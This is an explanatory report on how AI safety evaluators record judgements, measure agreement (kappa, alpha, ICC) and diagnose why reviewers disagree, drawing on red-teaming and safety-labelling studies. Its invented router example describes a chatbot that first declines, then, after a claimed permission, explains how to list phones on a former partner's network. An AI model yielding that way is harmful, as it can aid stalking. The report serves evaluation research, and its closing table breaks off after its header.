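# How conflicting and ageing human judgements of AI evaluation results are reconciled

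## What does a human judgement of a model output record, and how is agreement measured?

In human evaluation of an AI system, people read the system's output and record a judgement about it, such as whether it is harmful, correct or acceptable. Developers use these judgements when deciding whether to release a model and when testing whether a safeguard works. They also use them to check automated graders, which are programs (often language models) that label outputs when there are too many for people to read.

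In this report, "reviewer" covers the people that papers call annotators, raters or labellers. A reviewer judges an item, which may be a single answer, a long conversation or a test question. A rubric is a set of written instructions that explains what each label means. A judgement is one reviewer's decision on one item, at one time, under one version of the rubric.

Reviewers often label the same item differently, and a correct label can later become wrong because the model, a rule or an underlying fact has changed. How well anyone can resolve either problem depends on what the reviewers recorded at the time.

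### One transcript, three reviewers

Many safety judgements come from red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to elicit harmful behaviour from a model. In an invented example, a red teamer tells a home-support chatbot that she has lost the password to her router. Four turns in, she mentions that the router belongs to a former partner, and the model declines to continue. Two turns later, she claims to have the partner's permission, and the model explains how to reset the router and list every phone connected to it.

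Reviewer A, a network engineer, reads the whole conversation and labels it harmful but low in severity, because the manufacturer prints the same steps in its manual. Reviewer B, a former content moderator for a social network, also reads the whole conversation but labels it harmful and severe, because a stalker can use a list of connected phones to learn when someone is at home. Reviewer C, a contractor whose screen shows only the last question and answer, labels the exchange safe.

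Suppose the developer has decided to delay release if reviewers find more than 5 harmful transcripts in every 100. The router label then helps determine whether release is delayed, and someone may still rely on it long after the three reviewers have moved on. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how, after a campaign, staff work out which findings an existing policy covers, whether those findings violate it, and whether to write a new policy where none applies. OpenAI has also used red teamers' prompts as seeds for repeatable automated tests, for example with its image generator DALL-E 3.

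A simple vote gives "harmful" by two to one. That result leaves out that C never saw the turn about the former partner, and that A and B agree on the label but hold nearly opposite views of how much it matters.

### The fields of a usable record

OpenAI instructs its red teamers to document their findings, usually in a set format. According to Ahmad and colleagues, the common elements are the prompt and output (or the whole conversation), the category of the finding, a risk level on some scale, and notes on how the red teamer chose that level. These elements are a good core, but they don't include the reviewer's confidence or the version of the instructions. A record that can support later checks needs about nine fields.

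| Field | Entry for reviewer B | What nobody can answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Item | Full conversation, all turns visible | Did the reviewers judge the same thing? |
| Model version | Snapshot of 3 March | Does the finding still describe the model in use? |
| Reviewer | B | Do two labels come from two people, or from one person who changed their mind? |
| Label | Harmful | How many harmful outputs did the test find? |
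| Severity | High | Are two reviewers one step apart or at opposite ends? |
| Confidence | Fairly sure | Was a split a real dispute or a pair of guesses? |
| Reason | Reveals when the partner is home | Do two matching labels rest on the same ground, and does that ground still hold? |
| Rubric version | 2.1 | Did the reviewer change, or did the definition? |
| Date | 9 March | Did the judgement come before or after a change in the facts or the rules? |

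The choice of label categories limits what a record can show. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested AI agents that operate a smartphone for the user, at moments when the next tap could do harm, such as on a payment screen. They classified each next action as safe, unsafe, or a failure to do anything useful. One agent, AutoGLM 9B, took the unsafe action in only 9.5% of cases, so a harmful-or-harmless label would have rated it harmless 90.5% of the time. But it took the safe action in just 19.0% of cases. In the other 71.5%, it did nothing relevant to the decision, and this kind of harmlessness may disappear once the agent gets better at using a phone. If reviewers record only "harmless", no later analysis can separate the safe actions from the failures.

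Severity and confidence need separate fields for a similar reason. The reviewers for *Efficient LLM Safety Evaluation through Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) scored each response on a numerical scale, which the researchers then divided into three bands. Reviewers were instructed to put cases on the border between safe and unsafe in the middle, "suspicious" band, and large discrepancies between reviewers triggered a second round of human review. This is a sensible way to catch doubtful cases, but a middle score can mean either that the reviewer was sure the response was mildly bad or that the reviewer could not tell whether it was very bad or fine. These two judgements need different follow-up but can receive the same score.

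The item field should also record what the reviewer could see, including other people's labels. When Tang and colleagues built their benchmark, reviewers checked candidate cases in sequence and could see the initial label. Of the 477 recorded verdicts, 384 were "correct", 59 "wrong" and 34 "skip". A reviewer who can see the initial label may lean towards it, so the 384 confirmations are weaker evidence than 384 matching labels from people who worked separately. The researchers describe this step as quality control, not independent verification, and they measured agreement in a separate exercise with independent experts.

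### What teams keep

Alvarado Garcia, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice*, interviewed 22 people who build or reuse red-teaming datasets. They asked how practitioners define harm, assemble data and evaluate results. They did not count which fields practitioners store, so the study cannot show what percentage record the rubric version, for example. The interviews are still informative about several rows of the table.

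Only eight of the 22 reported any human evaluation or inspection of outputs. Most had no particular criterion for choosing evaluators, so a "reviewer" field would often hold nothing more useful than a name. Some relied on students or collaborators, and one hired workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks. Nineteen of the 22 studied single-turn exchanges, where the item is one prompt and one answer. Everyone who judges such an item is in the position of reviewer C. The interviewers also found that practitioners often did not specify who would bear the risk, and assessed harm for a generic user.

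One interviewee removed 100 copyright prompts from HarmBench, a public set of test cases, because their labels did not match his understanding of copyright violation. He may well have been right. If each label were stored with a reason and the rubric version, later users could see whether the original labellers had made a mistake or had deliberately applied a different definition.

The interviewees were mostly academics. Fifteen were PhD students and three worked in industry, where red teaming is often confidential, so the interviews are weak evidence about the records of large developers.

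Counts have to come from published papers in a neighbouring field, natural language processing. In *Who Annotates in NLP?*, Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) used a language model to extract the details of 2,667 human labelling tasks from 1,603 papers published between 2018 and 2025. The papers stated how the researchers recruited reviewers in 90.4% of tasks and the number of items in 86.0%. They mentioned training for reviewers in 18.7% and released the guidelines in 34.1%. Throughout the period, studies that used people to evaluate model outputs reported less than studies that built datasets.

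The 34.1% is uncertain because the category is fuzzy. When pairs of human readers checked a sample of papers for the same details, they agreed on whether a paper had released usable guidelines in only 66.2% of tasks. A project may also have included training that its paper doesn't mention. Even so, if two papers in three do not release the rubric, an outsider who disagrees with a label usually cannot find out what the label was supposed to mean.

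Red-teaming publications vary just as much in what they disclose about their instructions. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) covers 228 works, 38 on manual red teaming and 190 on automated methods. Some print their full prompts in an appendix. Others deliberately withhold them to prevent misuse, which is a fair reason, but readers still can't see the prompts. Some mention red teaming without describing the instructions.

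### Raw agreement and Cohen's kappa

The simplest measure of agreement between two reviewers is raw agreement, the share of items they labelled the same way. Suppose reviewers A and B judge the same 100 transcripts. They agree that 4 are harmful and 88 are safe. Of the remaining 8, A alone labels 4 harmful and B alone labels the other 4 harmful. They agree on 92 of the 100, so raw agreement is 92%.

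Most of that agreement would have happened by chance. Each reviewer labelled 8 transcripts harmful and 92 safe. If they had assigned those labels at random, both would have chosen "harmful" with probability 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.0064 and both would have chosen "safe" with probability 0.92 × 0.92 = 0.8464. The sum is 0.8528, or about 85% agreement.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen published in 1960, corrects for this. Write $p_o$ for the observed agreement and $p_e$ for the agreement expected by chance. Then

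$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

The numerator is the amount by which the reviewers' agreement exceeded chance, and the denominator is the most it could have exceeded chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. For the 100 transcripts, kappa is (0.92 − 0.8528) / (1 − 0.8528) = 0.0672 / 0.1472, or about 0.46.

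Kappa can change even when raw agreement stays the same. If the reviewers agree that 46 transcripts are harmful and 46 are safe, with 4 disagreements in each direction as before, raw agreement is still 0.92. Each reviewer now uses "harmful" half the time, so chance agreement is 0.5 and kappa is 0.42 / 0.5 = 0.84. If A instead labels 8 transcripts harmful while B, who has stopped reading, labels all 100 safe, raw agreement is again 0.92, but chance agreement is also 0.92, so kappa is 0.

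| Mix of labels | Both harmful | Both safe | Only A harmful | Only B harmful | Raw agreement | Expected by chance | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm is rare | 4 | 88 | 4 | 4 | 92% | 85% | 0.46 |
| Harm is common | 46 | 46 | 4 | 4 | 92% | 50% | 0.84 |
| B labels everything safe | 0 | 92 | 8 | 0 | 92% | 92% | 0 |

A report that gave only the 92% would make these three situations look identical.

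### Why rare harms lower kappa

Kappa's formula may partly explain the drop from 0.84 to 0.46, since the reviewers disagree on 8 transcripts in both cases. If two reviewers each label 95% of harmful transcripts and 95% of safe transcripts correctly, and their mistakes are independent, their kappa is 0.81 when half of all transcripts are harmful but about 0.45 when only 5% are. Their skill is the same in both settings, and so is their raw agreement, at 90.5%.

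When harm is rare, however, safe transcripts are so numerous that even a 5% error rate on them produces many false alarms. If 5% of transcripts are harmful, half of the "harmful" labels these reviewers assign are mistaken, compared with one in twenty if half the transcripts are harmful. The lower kappa therefore reflects a real weakness in the labels, because a single reviewer's "harmful" label is less trustworthy, but it doesn't prove that the reviewers were careless.

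The first table of counts shows the same thing if we look only at the transcripts A labels harmful. When harm is rare, B also labels 4 of those 8 transcripts harmful. When harm is common, B does so for 46 of 50. This is arguably the more useful number for a safety decision that depends on the harmful cases. Readers can easily calculate it from the four counts, which they can't recover from a published kappa alone.

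Published figures show the same pattern. Tang and colleagues had two experts independently label 158 phone-agent outputs. Raw agreement was 86.1%, lower than in the invented example, but kappa was 0.781. These figures imply a chance agreement of about 37%, close to the one-third expected when three categories are used roughly equally. On 40 outputs selected as borderline, raw agreement was 85.0% and kappa was 0.748.

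Two human readers in a study by Kunilovskaya and colleagues agreed on 88.7% of tasks about which agreement statistic a paper had used, and on the same percentage about whether it reported the reviewers' country of origin. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected coefficient explained below, was 0.815 for the statistic but −0.052 for the country of origin, which few papers report. The negative value matches a case in which, out of 71 tasks, the readers never both found a country of origin and only one of them found it on 8 tasks. The researchers attribute the value to the scarcity of positive cases and warn against reading it as deep disagreement. That seems right, but on this reconstruction the sample also has too few positive cases to show whether the readers could recognise one, however high their raw agreement.

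### Krippendorff's alpha

Cohen's kappa handles two reviewers who have both labelled every item. Real projects often have more reviewers than that, with gaps where someone was ill or ran out of time, and scales on which some disagreements are worse than others. Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, copes with all of this by counting disagreement in place of agreement:

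$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

$D_o$ is the observed disagreement, the average distance between labels that different reviewers gave to the same item. $D_e$ is the expected disagreement, the average distance between any two labels in the whole pool, regardless of item. For the 100 transcripts with rare harm, alpha is 0.46, almost the same as kappa.

Suppose A, B and C now rate four transcripts as 0 (safe), 1 (borderline) or 2 (harmful), but C does not rate the third.

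| Transcript | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | – |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Begin by ignoring the order of the scale, so that any two different labels are at distance 1. In transcript 1, two of the three pairs of reviewers differ, which gives an average distance of 2/3. In transcript 3 the only pair differs, which gives 1. Transcripts 2 and 4 contribute nothing. Each transcript counts in proportion to its number of labels, so $D_o$ = (3 × 2/3 + 2 × 1) / 11 = 4/11, or 0.36. C's missing label simply reduces the total from 12 to 11, and no one has to guess it or throw the transcript away. (A transcript with only one label would drop out, as it has nothing to compare.)

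To calculate $D_e$, we pool the 11 labels, which are four 0s, two 1s and five 2s. They form 55 pairs, of which 38 are unequal, so $D_e$ = 38/55 = 0.69. Alpha is 1 − 0.36/0.69, about 0.47.

This counts a disagreement between "borderline" and "harmful" as heavily as one between "safe" and "harmful", which seems too harsh. A common remedy is to square the difference between the numbers, so that one step counts 1 and two steps count 4. All the disagreements in the table are one step wide, so $D_o$ stays at 0.36. But the pool contains many 0s and 2s, so $D_e$ rises to 98/55 = 1.78 and alpha rises to about 0.80. If C had given transcript 1 a 0 instead of a 1, the ordered alpha would fall to 0.55, while the version that ignores order would fall only from 0.47 to 0.43.

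Using squared differences assumes that the step from safe to borderline is as large as the step from borderline to harmful, which a rubric may not justify. Alpha also has a version for ranked scales, which bases the distance between two categories on how many labels fall between them. An alpha reported without its distance measure is hard to interpret, because the same eleven labels gave 0.47 and 0.80 under different distance measures.

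### Agreement, consistency and accuracy

The measures so far compare one reviewer with another. Krippendorff called this reproducibility, and Amidei (2020), in *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity*, lists it alongside two other properties that readers can easily but wrongly infer from a high kappa.

Stability is a reviewer's agreement with themselves. The standard check is to give a reviewer some of the same items again after a delay and compare the labels. Amidei proposes a check that needs no second session, for reviewers who compare outputs in pairs. A reviewer who prefers answer 1 to answer 2 and answer 2 to answer 3, but then prefers answer 3 to answer 1, is being inconsistent. Where ties are allowed, 13 of the 27 possible patterns of preference over three answers are consistent, so someone choosing at random would pass 48% of the time. That figure replaces $p_e$ in the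 kappa formula. The method does not work for plain labels such as harmful and safe. It also works badly with a vague criterion like "overall quality", because the reviewer may be judging grammar in one pair and fluency in the next.

The other property is accuracy, the match between a reviewer's labels and a standard. Disagreement between reviewers limits how accurate they can both be. If A and B disagree on 8 of 100 transcripts, and the rubric calls for exactly one of two labels on each, then one of them is wrong on each of the 8. They have at least 8 errors between them, so they cannot both be more than 96% accurate. Agreement does not ensure accuracy, however, because both reviewers can make the same mistake. Suppose a specialist finds that 6 of the 88 transcripts both reviewers labelled safe contain working instructions for something dangerous. Their kappa is still 0.46, because it is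 calculated only from the two reviewers' labels. If A and B had missed the same transcripts and agreed on everything else, kappa would be 1.

Reviewers could plausibly share mistakes of this kind. Two reviewers who both see only the last turn of the router conversation will probably agree that it is safe. Shared mistakes can also come from a lack of knowledge. Ahmad and colleagues point out that as models become more capable, a person needs more knowledge to judge how risky an output is. Reviewers who lack that knowledge will tend to miss the same things.

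Accuracy has to be measured against a standard that someone sets. For the benchmark in *How Brittle is Agent Safety?* (2025), six experts, each with at least three years' experience in areas such as AI safety or cybersecurity policy, first labelled a pilot set of about 10% of the tasks. Only those who reached a fixed level of agreement with the lead annotators went on to the main work. This screens out people who have misread the guidelines, but it also makes the lead annotators' reading the standard, so any mistakes in that reading are treated as correct. A high kappa among the six afterwards is also partly a result of this selection.

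## How much do safety reviewers disagree, and why?

The AI developer Anthropic measured how much people agree on whether an attack on a chatbot has worked. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), it collected 38,961 attempts by paid testers to make its models say harmful things. Each tester scored their own success from 0 to 4. Three other reviewers then scored every transcript in a random sample of 1,000.

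Their scores often differed. Fleiss's kappa, a version of kappa for more than two reviewers, was 0.32 across the tester and the three reviewers. It rose to 0.49 when the researchers collapsed the scale into success (3 or 4) and failure (0 to 2), because a 3 and a 4 no longer counted as a disagreement. Leaving out the testers, who were marking their own work, raised it to 0.55. The researchers had not defined "harmful" for the testers because they considered the concept subjective. They also doubted whether crowdworkers could judge some of the material, such as instructions for making bombs or methamphetamine.

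### A hundred people on the same conversations

With three or four judgements per transcript, it is hard to tell whether disagreement comes from a contested transcript or one unusual reviewer. Aroyo, Taylor and colleagues (2023), in *DICES Dataset* (Diversity in Conversational AI Evaluation for Safety), avoided this problem by having 123 people in the United States each judge the same 350 conversations, in which someone had tried to provoke a chatbot. Each person answered 16 questions about possible harm, bias, misinformation, political content and policy violations in the chatbot's last reply. A "yes" to any question made that person's judgement "unsafe". The researchers removed 19 people for poor-quality work, which left 104 judgements per conversation. Just over 60% of these were "safe", 33% "unsafe" and 6% "unsure".

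In-house experts, who write the guidelines for this kind of review, also labelled every conversation. The crowd's majority disagreed with the expert label on 34% of them. The experts chose "unsafe" and the crowd "safe" on 30% of conversations, and the reverse happened on 4%. Since the experts called half the conversations safe and the crowd called 76% safe, chance would produce 50% agreement. The observed 66% agreement therefore gives a Cohen's kappa of about 0.32.

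Crowd and expert reviewers disagree more about some types of harm than others. Wang, Díaz and colleagues (2024), in *A Case for Moving Beyond “Gold Data” in AI Safety Evaluation*, found that crowd and expert labels correlated at about 0.96 for conversations about violence and gore but at only 0.25 for personal insults. Many topics had few conversations, so most differences between topics are uncertain. When the researchers sorted the labels by the reason given, the correlation was 0.70 for political affiliation, 0.66 for harmful content and 0.39 for violations of specific policies. The experts had inside knowledge of those policies, so the low correlation for policy violations may reflect differences in knowledge more than differences in values.

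In *Annotation alignment*, Movva, Koh and Pierson (2024) compared each crowd member's labels with the share of the whole panel that had called each conversation unsafe. The median person's correlation with the panel was 0.51. For the average of three randomly chosen people, it was 0.72. When the researchers split the panel into random halves, the averages of the two halves correlated at 0.95.

From that last number we can estimate the agreement between two people. If any two reviewers correlate at $r$ on average, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the correlation to expect between the average of $k$ reviewers and the average of another $k$:

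$$r_k = \frac{k\,r}{1 + (k-1)\,r}$$

Movva and colleagues had 112 reviewers, so each half contained 56. Setting $r_{56}$ to 0.95 gives an $r$ of about 0.25. The two halves of the panel give nearly the same answer, even though any two reviewers agree only weakly.

### Why the coefficients cannot be ranked

Recent benchmarks often report much higher agreement. In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), Cohen's kappa ranged from 0.64 to 1.00 across English, Yoruba and Nigerian Pidgin. Reviewers disagreed about harmful content on 2.5% to 4.7% of responses, depending on the language, and agreement was no better in English than in the other two. Every kappa for refusals was 1.00, but software had flagged the refusals before people verified them.

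*Anecdoctoring* (2025) compared two human reviewers and an automated grader on whether a model had complied with a harmful request. Agreement, measured by Fleiss's kappa, was 0.962 for a sample from the United States and 0.650 for one from India. One of the two reviewers of the Indian sample was much more cautious about scoring an attack as successful, while the other matched the grader perfectly. When the researchers lowered the threshold for success from a score of 4 to 3, the Indian figure rose to 0.985. The low initial figure therefore came from one reviewer's use of one point on the scale rather than from a deep cultural difference.

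| Study | Whose labels | Type of label | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ganguli and colleagues | Tester and three reviewers | Five-point scale | 0.32 |
| Ganguli and colleagues | Three reviewers | Success or failure | 0.55 |
| Aroyo and colleagues | Crowd majority and expert label | Safe or unsafe | 0.32 (calculated above) |
| *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* | Human reviewers | Several, including pre-flagged refusals | 0.64–1.00 |
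| *Anecdoctoring*, India | Two reviewers and an automated grader | Success or failure | 0.650 or 0.985, depending on the cutoff |

The two figures of 0.32 measure very different things. One measures agreement among individuals on a five-point scale, where ratings that are close but not identical count as disagreement. The other compares the majority view of a large crowd with an expert label on a two-way choice. DICES also deliberately used a sample in which half the conversations were unsafe, so its kappa would not apply to ordinary traffic with a different share of unsafe conversations.

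A low agreement figure at least shows that someone checked whether reviewers agree. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) covers 76 red-teaming papers and urges researchers to state their criteria for harm, but its first author alone provided the human labels, so there is no agreement figure for them.

### Mistakes, unclear rules and different values

A coefficient measures how much reviewers disagree, but not why. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) names three causes of disagreement. In an operational failure, the reviewer misunderstands the task or carries it out badly. Under policy ambiguity, the reviewer follows the rubric, but its wording allows more than one reading. For example, a ban on "offensive language" doesn't specify whether a history lesson may quote a slur. Under value pluralism, reviewers hold different views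 of what is harmful.

A majority vote treats all three causes of disagreement the same way, but they need different remedies. Better training and quality control can reduce operational failures, and a clearer rubric can remove an ambiguity. If reviewers' values differ, someone has to decide whose view counts, even if the rubric is reworded.

Oesterling and colleagues admit that ambiguity and values are hard to separate, because anyone who clarifies a vague rule has to choose what the rule should protect. The scheme also doesn't easily account for disagreement caused by a lack of knowledge. A crowdworker may understand the task, the rubric and their own values but still be unable to tell whether a recipe for a drug would work.

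### Working out a reviewer's rule from their labels

Oesterling and colleagues try to find the causes of disagreement without asking reviewers for their reasons, because asking takes time and people often explain their own decisions badly. To list concepts that might matter for safety, they used a language model to extract words and phrases from an existing dataset, then merged duplicates. This left 483 concepts, such as "ammunition". Software then marks which concepts occur in each item, usually about ten.

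For each reviewer, the method fits a simple rule that predicts their labels from these concepts. The rule treats an item as safe unless some concept pushes it towards unsafe. One version adds up weights for the concepts. Another lists combinations of concepts, any one of which makes the item unsafe. Comparing two reviewers' rules shows which conditions only one of them uses. The concepts are meant to capture only what is in the text, so that any difference between the rules comes from how the reviewers weigh it.

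The researchers tested the method mainly on five language models acting as reviewers. The abstract reports accuracy above 80%, but the detailed results exceed 80% in only 5 of the 20 combinations of model, dataset and type of rule. The rules made of combinations caught between 47% and 78% of the items that the model had labelled unsafe. In a more convincing test, the researchers instructed one copy of a model to treat weapons as safe and another to treat drugs as safe, and the learned rules correctly reflected the difference. The method also predicted the datasets' original human labels with about 90% accuracy on one dataset and 76% on the other, but each item had a single label, and the labels did not track any particular person's judgements.

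Testing the method on people is harder, because researchers can't give a person a known rule as they can a model. Oesterling and colleagues applied the method to the DICES reviewers and compared each person's rule with one learned from the expert labels. Some reviewers had marked conversations unsafe because the user was offensive, even though the chatbot answered safely. The researchers classify this as an operational failure, because the task was to judge the reply. Other reviewers objected when the chatbot changed the subject without rejecting an offensive remark, or when it asked a follow-up question about a harmful topic. The researchers attribute both objections to an ambiguous policy.

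To look for differences in values, they compared demographic groups. Millennials, for instance, had a rule that people from Generation X and older did not. It applied to a conversation in which the user claimed that the Earth is flat and the chatbot replied kindly before changing the subject. But group membership explains only part of the disagreement. Movva and colleagues measured how closely the DICES reviewers' labels matched GPT-4's, and found that this often varied as much among people of the same race and gender as across the whole panel.

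The method can locate a disagreement, but the researchers had to infer the cause themselves. A conversation from DICES shows how hard that is. A user asks an insulting question about the build of Asian people, and the chatbot replies that it may not be the best one to answer and asks why the user wants to know. The experts, whose judgements serve as the standard, labelled this unsafe because of bias, while 70 of the 104 crowd reviewers labelled it safe. The reply contains nothing biased, and the experts' label is compatible with two explanations. Perhaps they were reacting to the user's words, which would be an operational failure if a crowdworker did it. Or perhaps they thought a safe reply must challenge the question, which is one reading of an ambiguous policy.

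### Three psychiatrists, 360 answers

A more direct approach is to interview the reviewers. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) did this with three certified psychiatrists in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, a Stanford-led study. After a 90-minute session to align their use of the rubric, each psychiatrist independently scored 360 responses from four language models to invented messages about mental health problems. They rated each response on a five-point scale for eight factors, including the severity of potential harm, empathy, and how clearly the model stated its limits.

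The researchers measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, or ICC. This is roughly the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses and not from the reviewers. It ranged from 0.087 for boundaries and disclaimers to 0.295 for active listening, and by a common convention anything below 0.40 is poor. Scores also diverged more for suicide than for attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder, with average deviations of 0.598 and 0.461 points. (Responses about hallucinations were marginally higher still, at 0.602, although the abstract puts suicide and self-harm first.)

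In the interviews, each psychiatrist described a different clinical orientation. Expert A put safety first, asking whether a response could hurt someone, and gave the highest average score, 4.19. Expert B cared most about whether the person would stay engaged and seek help, and averaged 3.76. Expert C stressed cultural context and averaged 3.64. On boundaries, C gave a high score only if the model explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, while A was satisfied if the response did not pose as therapy and suggested professional help.

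This is good evidence that careful experts can apply different standards. It is weaker evidence that the differences come from three clinical schools, because each orientation has only one representative, so its effect cannot be separated from that of personality or a general opinion of chatbots. The explanations also came after the scores, and before seeing the results one might well have expected the safety-first psychiatrist to be the strictest.

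It is also unclear whether Expert C was consistently strict, because the paper describes the scales in two incompatible ways. In one place 5 is the best score on every factor, while in another a higher score on the harm factors means more harm. C averaged 4.73 for severity and 4.78 for likelihood of harm. If higher scores mean more harm, C saw a great deal of it, which fits the picture of a consistently strict reviewer, but if 5 is the best score, C saw hardly any.

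### Can such scores be averaged?

In a Stanford news article about the work, *Study exposes major flaw in AI mental health safety testing*, Jafari argues that when experts disagree, averaging the judgements of even 1,000 of them will not reach the truth. According to the article, the three orientations are incompatible and cannot be averaged.

Whether the average is stable is a different question from whether it is the right standard. On stability, the study's own figures suggest the opposite. The paper reports the reliability of one expert and of the average of three, and the Spearman–Brown formula can use these figures to estimate the reliability of larger panels if the new members resemble the first three.

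| Factor | One expert | Average of three | Average of thirty (projected) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | 0.74 |
| Severity of potential harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | 0.87 |
| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.93 |

So two large panels would probably produce similar averages, as the two halves of the DICES panel did. The university's article reports that more than 100 psychiatrists split almost evenly in an informal poll at a conference, but it gives no figures. An even split would be consistent with the projection, because a second audience could split the same way.

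When experts rank responses in opposite orders, the differences between responses can cancel out in the averages. Jafari and colleagues interpret the Krippendorff's alpha of −0.203 for boundaries as systematic disagreement worse than chance. But alpha can also fall below zero when reviewers rank the responses identically and use different parts of the scale. Suppose one expert scores two responses 4 and 5, while another scores them 2 and 3. With squared distances, the observed disagreement is 4 and the expected disagreement is 20/6, so alpha is 1 − 4/3.33 = −0.20.

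Something like this seems to have happened. The ICC for boundaries is tiny but positive, and its confidence interval excludes zero, so responses that one expert scored highly tended, very slightly, to get relatively high scores from the others. Expert C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses (92%), whichever scores the others gave. A's score therefore hardly matters to the result the paper emphasises, which is that C gave a 2 in 96% of the cases where A gave a 4.

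Averaging scores like these does little damage if the purpose is to rank responses or models. If A gives three responses 3, 4 and 5 and C gives each of them 2, the averages are 2.5, 3 and 3.5, which preserves A's order. Averaging matters much more if there is a pass mark. With a pass mark of 3, A would pass all three responses and C would fail them all, but the average would pass two, for reasons neither expert would give. The claim that these judgements cannot be averaged is therefore too strong in general but mostly right for deciding whether a response is safe enough.

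The dispute over boundaries may also not be about values. A rubric could state whether an explicit reminder is required, and both A and C could apply that rule, even though A might find it too strict or C too lax. Jafari and colleagues doubt that more calibration would help and worry that long discussion would produce conformity, but they did not run a second round with a revised rubric, so the study leaves this open.

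Evidence from the same field suggests that narrower questions can help reviewers agree. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), clinicians rated the safety of simulated conversations with a rubric called VERA-MH, whose heading on AI boundaries covers specific acts, such as sharing information about suicide methods or diagnosing the user. *VERA-MH* (2026), a paper on the rubric, reports that the calibrated clinicians reached a chance-corrected agreement of 0.77. The psychosis study *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) also reports substantial agreement on criteria written with clinicians, even though its reviewers do not appear to have been specialists.

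These results suggest that clinicians do not inevitably disagree about the safety of chatbots. They do not refute the Stanford study, because the questions, scales and coefficients differ. A narrow rubric can also produce agreement by leaving out whatever people disagree about.

### Asking for a view or asking for a ruling

The meaning of a disagreement depends partly on what reviewers were asked to do. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2022) argue in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* that people who design a labelling task should choose between two approaches. Reviewers give their own view under descriptive instructions and apply a written rule, whatever they think of it, under prescriptive ones.

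For the router conversation in the previous section, a descriptive question would be whether the reviewer finds the chatbot's answer acceptable. If two people who have read everything disagree, neither has made a mistake, and their disagreement is a finding about their opinions. A prescriptive question would be whether the answer helps someone identify devices on a network that may belong to another person. If reviewers disagree about that, one of them has made a mistake or the rule needs to be improved.

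A developer that wants to know how the public would react needs descriptive labels, while one that wants to enforce a policy consistently needs prescriptive ones. Prescriptive labels still involve value judgements, but whoever writes the rule makes them instead of the reviewers.

Disagreement is harder to interpret when a study mixes the two approaches. The DICES questions look prescriptive because they contain definitions (unfair bias, for example, means inciting hatred against a person or group). But the researchers recruited people for their varied views and treat the differences as diversity. Much of the 34% gap between the crowd and the experts could be error by one side or the other if people were applying a rule, but not if they were giving their opinions. It's impossible to tell from the labels alone which of these each person thought they were doing.

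### What fixed categories hide

Even a well-chosen question can limit what reviewers can report. In *Just a Strange Pic* (2025), Wang, Díaz and colleagues asked 637 people to judge images from Adversarial Nibbler, a dataset of prompts designed to make image generators produce unsafe pictures. Each person saw about 50 of 1,000 prompt-image pairs. Reviewers rated how harmful they found each image and how harmful others would find it, and could tick reasons such as bias, violence or sexual content. They could also leave comments, and wrote 5,372.

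Many comments express fear, which the categories don't capture. Reviewers called distorted faces scary and worried that a child hanging from a railing might fall. One wrote that an image was frightening unless you knew the red liquid was paint, since most people would assume it was blood. Comments expressing fear were most often about violent images, and next most often about images the reviewers had not rated harmful.

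Two people who tick "violence" might be objecting to different things, one to a threatening scene and the other to a badly drawn face. Reviewers who share a concern also sometimes choose different boxes because none of them fits. People also tended to rate harm to others above harm to themselves, so a question that doesn't specify who is harmed can create disagreement between reviewers who would agree if asked about each separately.

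The comments were optional, so they are not a representative sample of what reviewers thought. A third of the reviewers left none, and 90 left more than 20 each. The researchers also used a language model to detect moral themes in the comments, and some of that analysis is unreliable. They highlight purity, a theme connected with disgust. In a test on existing data, however, the model found only 20% of the texts about purity, and only 31% of the texts it flagged were about it, so the comments themselves are better evidence than the theme counts.

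### Disagreement without a viewpoint

Not every unusual label reflects a neglected perspective. About 15% of the original DICES reviewers failed the quality check, some because they worked suspiciously fast and others because they gave every conversation the same label. Such checks catch only the obvious cases. Aroyo and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot yet distinguish sincere differences of belief from noise caused by reviewer error, poor task design or low-quality items.

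Inattention can lower agreement considerably even when no reviewer holds an unusual opinion. As a rough illustration, suppose that half of the items are harmful, that all careful reviewers agree, and that 15% of reviewers flip a coin. Two reviewers' ratings are then correlated only if both are careful, so the average correlation between two reviewers is 0.85 × 0.85, or about 0.72, instead of 1.

The same calculation suggests that inattention does not fully explain the disagreement in DICES. Half of the reviewers would have to be guessing to bring the average correlation down to 0.25. That seems implausible after the worst reviewers had been removed, though reviewers who paid attention only part of the time would have a similar effect.

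Misreading is harder to spot because it can be consistent. Someone who always judges the user's message instead of the chatbot's reply will produce a stable pattern, which can easily look like a principled view in a statistical model. A suspicious pattern also doesn't prove carelessness. Expert C's long run of 2s resembles the behaviour that got people removed from DICES, but C's explanation was that higher scores were reserved for responses with an explicit reminder. That can be checked, because if it is true, such reminders should be concentrated among the 28 responses that did not receive a 2.

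### Evidence that would separate the causes

The explanations make different predictions about what happens when reviewers see more items, or see the same item again.

| Cause | Same item after a delay | Easy item that tests the instructions | Disputed item under a clearer rule |
|---|---|---|---|
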